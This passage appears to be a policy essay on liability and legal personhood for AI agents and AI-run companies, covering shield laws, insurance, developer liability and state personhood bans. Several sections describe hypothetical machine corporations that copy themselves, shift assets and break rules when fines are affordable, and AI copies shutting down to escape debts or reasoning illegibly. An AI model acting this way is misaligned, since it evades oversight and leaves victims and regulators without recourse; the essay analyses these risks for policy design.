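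This reply addresses the risk of war better than the risk of losing control. If trade made the AI strong enough to win a war nine times out of ten, it could expect 72 percent from fighting, and humans only 8 percent. Both sides would still prefer peace, but humans might have to accept a settlement that left them with little more than 8 percent. Hoel and Aguirre could fairly call that disempowerment, even without a war.

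### Machine corporations

In practical terms, Hoel and Aguirre worry most about companies run entirely by AI, which they call machine corporations or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group goes to court, moves the assets to sister companies and creates new companies.

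The people running a competing company risk prison as well as fines if they break the law, but an M-corp risks only a fine or dissolution. Prosecutors might also have to search billions of documents for evidence of its intent, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read. LoPucki made a similar argument about memberless companies in 2018.

Hoel goes too far in saying that an AI that runs a company inherits the company's rights. A purchasing manager at General Motors does not inherit its rights, and under Delaware's draft only a company's owner could start a lawsuit in its name. But if no human ever overrules the AI, the difference between running a company and having its rights may matter little in practice.

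Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have an identifiable human who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also create a national registry linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make the developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. These measures would help the printer seller find someone who can stop the agent, but they might not help the seller get paid, because the responsible human could have as little money as the company. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they do not know how to prevent people from accepting money to act as the accountable human, a problem banks already have with nominees.

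Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, dispute the claim that rights would prevent humans from stopping a dangerous AI. They argue that even if an AI had the fundamental rights of a natural person, American law would let officials suspend it, provided they saved its state so that it could resume later and reviewed its safety regularly. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. AI-run companies are less of a problem, because governments can dissolve the companies they create. This answers the legal objection well, but a suspension order is useful only if somebody can find all the copies of the AI.

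### What would a judgment against an AI mean?

Suppose a legislature made the printer agent a legal person, and the firm still used it to buy printers. The AI could then be the firm's legal agent, as a human purchasing clerk can. If the seller had good reason to trust the AI's authority, it could probably still make the firm pay for all 1,000 printers. But the firm could now claim its $180,000 loss from the AI.

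The seller would be worse off if the AI bought the printers for itself and resold them badly. If the AI had $30,000 left and earned $5,000 a month after paying for computing, the seller could take the $30,000 at once but would have to wait almost three years for the other $170,000. If the AI owned nothing, a judgment against it would be what *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls "an empty formality". The article also warns that humans could use AI persons as fronts.

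The seller would also need to know which AI owed the money. The developer might be running 1,000 copies of the same model. If only the copy that placed the order owed the debt, it could escape the debt by handing its plans to a new copy and shutting down. If every copy owed it, the seller could take money from agents that had nothing to do with the order. Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies with the same goals that can coordinate are best described as one decision-maker. That may be a good way to predict what the copies will do, but it would be unreasonable to expect a seller trying to collect $200,000 to prove that 1,000 programs have the same goals.

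A registry could solve this by attaching the debt to a registered account, whichever copy or version of the software controlled it. But a registered account that owns property and owes debts is very close to a company. Salib and Goldstein model their package of rights on those that companies already have, and an LLC with enough money in it can provide most of what a creditor needs from an AI person.

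Salib and Goldstein argue that fines can deter an AI that owns property because it has something to lose. This works if the AI wants money for later and expects to be around to spend it. Fines may not deter an agent that cares only about completing today's purchase. Its developer could train it to avoid debts, but would have less reason to do so if only the AI were liable for them.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest splitting up the usual bundle of rights and duties of legal personhood. For instance, a legislature could let courts sanction an AI without deciding whether it is conscious. Someone would still have to supply the money to pay any financial sanction.

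Other critics think that AI personhood would mainly benefit companies. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compares robot rights to corporate rights and expects them to protect the AI industry from accountability. Companies have already tried to avoid responsibility in other ways. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe how Character.AI, when sued for wrongful death, argued that users had a right to receive its chatbot's words as speech, and that product-liability law did not apply because it offered a service. A federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument in May 2025.

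### State laws against AI personhood

At least three American states have already ruled out legal personality for AI, and a fourth appears to have joined them:

- **Idaho (2022)** denies personhood to AI, as well as to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment.
- **North Dakota (2023)** excludes AI from its statutory definition of a person.
- **Utah (2024)** forbids government entities to grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it.
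- **Tennessee's** legislature had passed a similar bill, SB 837, by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in late June, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of research on these bills, counts it among the four that have passed.

These laws barely affect today's contracts. No state treats software as a party, so the firm is the buyer of the printers with or without a ban. The laws also don't cover companies. Hoel and Aguirre point out that a ban on AI personhood would not stop an M-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the software running it.

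Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. Its title is "Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood" (LegiList, *HB 469*, 2025). The bill would also bar AI systems from being spouses, managers or property owners (*Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming AI (Evans, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025).

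If the bill passed, Manfred could not be the manager of its Ohio company, Aineko LLC. But the company could appoint a human manager who approved whatever Manfred suggested. The bill went to a House committee in September 2025 and was still pending in June 2026. It will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026.

Oklahoma's House passed its own bill, HB 3546, by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A committee then recommended it, but The Regulatory Review did not report it as law in June. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*. South Carolina, Washington and Missouri also had bills pending in June.

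Such laws prevent judges from recognising an AI as a person until a later legislature repeals them, so The Regulatory Review exaggerates when it objects that they close the question permanently. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* makes the more practical criticism that courts can already hold several parties responsible for harm done by AI, and a ban on personhood does not decide which of them should pay. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming the AI, deals with the sponsors' worry more directly and takes no position on whether an AI could be a person.

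## How limited liability changes developers' incentives

A company run by an AI agent may have very little money, which is bad for a seller trying to collect a debt. This lack of money also affects how much care people take before anything goes wrong.

### The judgment-proof problem

Someone is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how this changes their behaviour. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything either way.

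Suppose a company's AI agent has a 10 percent chance each year of causing someone else a $1 million loss. A safeguard that costs $40,000 a year would cut the chance to 2 percent. It would prevent an average of $80,000 of harm a year, so a company that could pay the full $1 million would buy it. A company with only $50,000 to lose would save 8 percent of that, or $4,000 a year, so it would not buy the safeguard. It would need at least $500,000 to lose for the safeguard to pay for itself.

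Such a company will also take on business that costs society more than it earns. Even with the safeguard, running the agent costs society $60,000 a year: $40,000 for the safeguard and $20,000 for the remaining risk. But a company that skips the safeguard expects to lose only $5,000 a year, so it will run the agent for a profit of $6,000.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the company owes damages whenever its agent causes harm. Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule. A company that takes proper care is then not liable, so having $400,000 at stake would be enough to make it buy the safeguard, though having $50,000 at stake would not.

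Shavell's model leaves out reputation, which gives many companies another reason to be careful. It also doesn't include a separate developer, but its result affects developers too. If a developer offers the safeguard as an optional feature, a customer with $50,000 will pay at most $4,000 for it, so even a rich and well-meaning developer would struggle to sell it.

### Zucca's model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank applies this kind of analysis to AI in *Personhood for AI Entities*, a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and a separate pool of assets, and asks when this is compatible with efficient care, the level at which another dollar spent on safety would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Companies run by AI agents already have limited liability and separate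 assets, so most of the argument applies to them too.

AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them. Suppose an owner has $1 million and 20 delivery drones, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. A $4,000 safeguard would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. If one company holds the money and all the drones, each safeguard reduces its expected liability by well over $4,000. But if the owner puts each drone in its own company with $50,000, that is the most each company can lose. A safeguard then reduces expected liability by only $400, so the owner doesn't buy any.

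The operator has taken no money out of the business, and all 20 companies would satisfy a rule that required $50,000 each. Zucca finds that the entities need not be tiny, because those with a few units of activity keep most of the protection from liability. With four drones and $200,000 in each company, a safeguard would still save at most $1,600. A human manager might decide that keeping 20 sets of accounts was not worth the trouble, but an AI agent can do the paperwork. Meow already recommends a separate company for every agent.

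The entities may also share a defect. Suppose 1,000 companies run on the same AI model, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, there will be about ten a year and rarely more than 20, so an insurer can plan for them. If they all come from one flaw in the model, there may be 99 years with no losses and one year with 1,000. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the bad year costs $1 billion, and the companies have only $50 million between them.

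Only the developer can fix such a flaw for everybody. Zucca argues that its incentive is therefore decisive, but that under current rules it pays for only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. Suppose $2 million of testing a year would cut the chance of the flaw from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, preventing $8 million of harm on average. A developer that expected to pay for 5 percent of the harm would save only $400,000 by testing, so it would skip the testing.

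Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who could not negotiate the price. Financial rules make the lender keep at least 5 percent of the risk. Efficient care would require the developer to keep nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. The 5 percent rule has a different purpose, but Zucca uses it to show how far existing practice is from that level.

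There is reason to ask developers to bear nearly all of the loss, even though a 25 percent share would justify the testing in my example. Each extra round of testing usually finds less, so the last round worth doing is barely worth its cost even to a developer that bears the whole loss. A developer that bears less will stop too early. If nobody can observe a developer's safety work, Zucca would have it bear the full harm, including the part that deployers can pay, presumably because deployers cannot reward care they cannot see.

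Capital rules can also fail to account for rare, large losses. Regulators may require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. A flaw with a 0.4 percent annual chance of causing a $1 billion loss can fall entirely outside that standard. Cutting the chance to 0.1 percent would prevent $3 million of harm a year on average but might not reduce the required capital at all.

Zucca still thinks limited liability can work for AI entities. Courts would have to add up the liability of entities under common control, and developers would have to answer for defects in their models and hold capital to pay for them. Regulators would have to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

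The proposal depends on distinguishing a defect from a bad instruction. The order for 101 two-packs of dog food could have come from either. If courts called every such mistake a defect, users would have less reason to write clear instructions.

### Companies that copy themselves

Zucca's operator can split a business once and stop, but Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations would keep splitting to stay ahead of regulators. Markovic compares this repeated splitting to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker controls many fake identities on a network, except that these identities would be registered companies with the right to sue. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an earlier version of the idea, a "suicidal corporation" that carries out another company's legal or illegal goal and then ceases to exist.

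Hoel and Aguirre argue that a machine corporation can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose breaking the rule earns $100,000 and carries a 50 percent chance of a $1 million fine. A company that can pay the fine expects to lose $500,000, so it obeys, but a machine corporation with only $50,000 expects to lose $25,000 and breaks the rule. Raising the fine to $10 million would not change its decision, because it still could not lose more than $50,000.

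What AI adds to the older problem of shell companies is the speed of copying and the lack of a manager who fears prison.

Hoel and Aguirre suggest requiring every company to have a human with real control over it. They also suggest using the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, to cut machine corporations off from banks. They have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. A government that cannot dissolve a company in the Marshall Islands could still stop its own banks from serving it, though this would do little about a company paid in stablecoins.

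Adding up liability across the group, as Zucca suggests, would help if one person owned all the companies. If the companies shared only copies of the same software, a court would first have to decide whether that counts as common control.

### Suppliers and strangers

A seller chooses its customers, and besides demanding cash or a guarantee, it can check a buyer's finances or charge more. If 2 percent of orders from thinly funded companies go unpaid and the seller recovers nothing on them, it can charge those companies $204.08 per printer and still receive $200 on average. The buyer then pays for the risk it creates, so it has a reason to hold more money or show that its agent has a spending limit.

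A cyclist hit by a delivery drone never agreed to deal with the drone's owner, and could not have checked the owner's bank balance or charged the owner for flying the drone overhead.

Giving owners the same protection against contract debts and injury claims is hardest to justify when the victim is a stranger. A legislature could keep the protection for contracts between businesses and weaken it for injuries. Delaware's draft law protects owners equally against both, and the notices it requires go only to those who deal with the company. Owners remain liable for their own carelessness, however, so the cyclist could still sue an owner who personally sent the drone out in a storm.

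The distinction between the two groups is not always clear. A shop that sells a $30 cable on credit will not investigate the buyer, and a seller's AI agent may accept an order within a second. But those sellers could change how they do business, while the cyclist can do little to avoid the risk other than stay home.

### The case for a shield

Limited liability also makes some useful experiments possible. Suppose a founder who owns a $400,000 house wants to try an AI-run business that should earn $30,000 a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected harm is $10,000, so the experiment is worth running, but the founder may sensibly refuse to risk the house. Forming a company would protect it. Investors with no say in the daily business have even more reason to want that protection.

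Limited liability can also persuade owners to register. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel and colleagues argue that their proposed company, the A-corp, would tie the actions of a changing collection of AI models and copies to particular human owners. That benefit is lost if the owners prefer to stay anonymous.

I think this is a reasonable case for protecting someone who runs a small trial. It is a much weaker case for protecting a developer that sells the same model to a thousand businesses, because a failure at that scale would not be small.

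The size of the liability shield also affects developers' incentives. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, an online post, discusses law professor Nadia Batenka's proposal that AI personhood should come in degrees. One worry is that if the shield grew with a model's autonomy, developers could gain protection by releasing more autonomous models. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article on AI as a company manager, argues that AI managers are desirable only if they create more value than AI used as a tool.

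### Five remedies compared

Return to the company with $50,000 and a $40,000 safeguard, and suppose its owner has a $400,000 house. The remedies differ greatly in how much the safeguard would save:

| Rule | Average yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Present shield | $4,000 |
| Minimum capital of $100,000 | $8,000 |
| Compulsory $1 million insurance, if the insurer can check for the safeguard | $80,000 |
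| The same insurance, if the insurer cannot check | Nothing |
| Owner always liable | $36,000 |
| Owner liable in one case out of four, through veil piercing | $12,000 |
| Developer liable for the whole loss | $80,000, saved by the developer |

Only the rows above $40,000 would get anyone to buy it.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that a **minimum capital** requirement keeps out the people who would take the least care but does not make the others more careful. It also keeps out some people whose activities would be worthwhile, so the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. Companies may respond better than the individuals Shavell studies, because their owners can put in more money and then have more to lose. But a minimum for each company still gives owners a reason to split their businesses into several companies.

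Compulsory insurance looks better, because a fair premium reflects the whole harm. A $1 million policy would cost $100,000 a year without the safeguard and $20,000 with it. The company would not buy the policy voluntarily, because 95 percent of the premium would cover losses it could otherwise leave to the victim.

The rule could still exclude good businesses. The safeguard and the premium together cost $60,000, which a company with $50,000 can't pay upfront even if it expects to earn $90,000 by year's end. And if the insurer can't tell careful customers from careless ones, insurance makes both less careful. Shavell concludes that a minimum asset rule may then be better. An insurer can easily check whether an agent has a spending cap, but judging how well a developer trained the model would be much harder.

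### Will insurers cover AI agents?

Some insurers have moved toward covering AI losses and others toward excluding them. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI losses from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

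Specialists have started to sell the missing cover. In 2025 the startup Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform badly. It pays when a tool performs worse than expected, not for every mistake. Under such a policy, Air Canada could have claimed for Moffatt's refund only if its chatbot had been less accurate than the insurer expected.

Some insurance for AI agents is available, but its coverage is narrow, so a law requiring $1 million of insurance for every agent might in practice ban many of them. A flaw that hits 1,000 companies at once would be the hardest risk to insure.

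### Reaching the owners

**Owner liability** in the table falls only $4,000 short of making the safeguard worth buying, so a slightly richer owner would buy it. In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders liable for a corporation's torts in proportion to their shares, while keeping limited liability for contracts. This would help the cyclist, but not if the owner were another company with only $50,000.

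Courts can already make owners pay a company's debts, which is called **veil piercing**. It gives a weaker incentive because owners cannot predict when a court will do it. Courts also base the decision partly on sloppy bookkeeping, and an AI agent can keep flawless accounts for 20 companies, so courts may hold fewer owners liable in future.

Courts could instead look at the group as a whole. *Corporate Family Matters* (Chatman, 2021) says that American corporate law has no statutory scheme for the relationships between companies in a group, which bad actors can exploit. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Brazil's Supreme Court went further in 2024, when it froze the assets of a Starlink subsidiary because X had disobeyed the court. It reasoned that Elon Musk's control made the two companies a single economic group. The review discusses *Overcoming Corporate Separateness* (Pargendler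 and Pasqualeto, 2026), which traces group liability back to early rules that protected workers.

This approach, applied to the 20 drone companies, would give the cyclist a claim on the full $1 million. It is harsh on a sister company's outside investors, who may have had nothing to do with the drone.

### Reaching the developer

None of this applies to a developer that does not own the company. The abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution distinguishes cases where one firm builds and deploys an agent from cases where the developer and deployer are different but known. In the first group, the developer is already responsible as the deployer. In the second, *From Slaves to Synths?* warns of a new version of the moral hazard created by limited liability, in which developers "program autonomy into systems and then disclaim control".

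The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive limits that option. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A developer can be liable for a defect without being careless, and its terms of service cannot exclude that liability. If one company supplies a defective model and another builds it into an agent, the victim can generally sue either. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the victim shows that it is likely.

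The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. But only humans can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. The directive covers the cyclist, and also someone whose agent destroys the family photographs because of a safety defect.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the printer firm can't use it to recover $180,000, and the woman whose agent bought 22 printers can't use it either. They would have to rely on national law and their contracts with the developer, which probably disclaim responsibility. In 2025, the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

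Even for injuries, the directive falls short of Zucca's remedy. A developer can often escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply non-commercially. It does not require developers to hold capital or buy insurance, so a startup with $50,000 whose model runs 1,000 companies could be as judgment proof as its customers.
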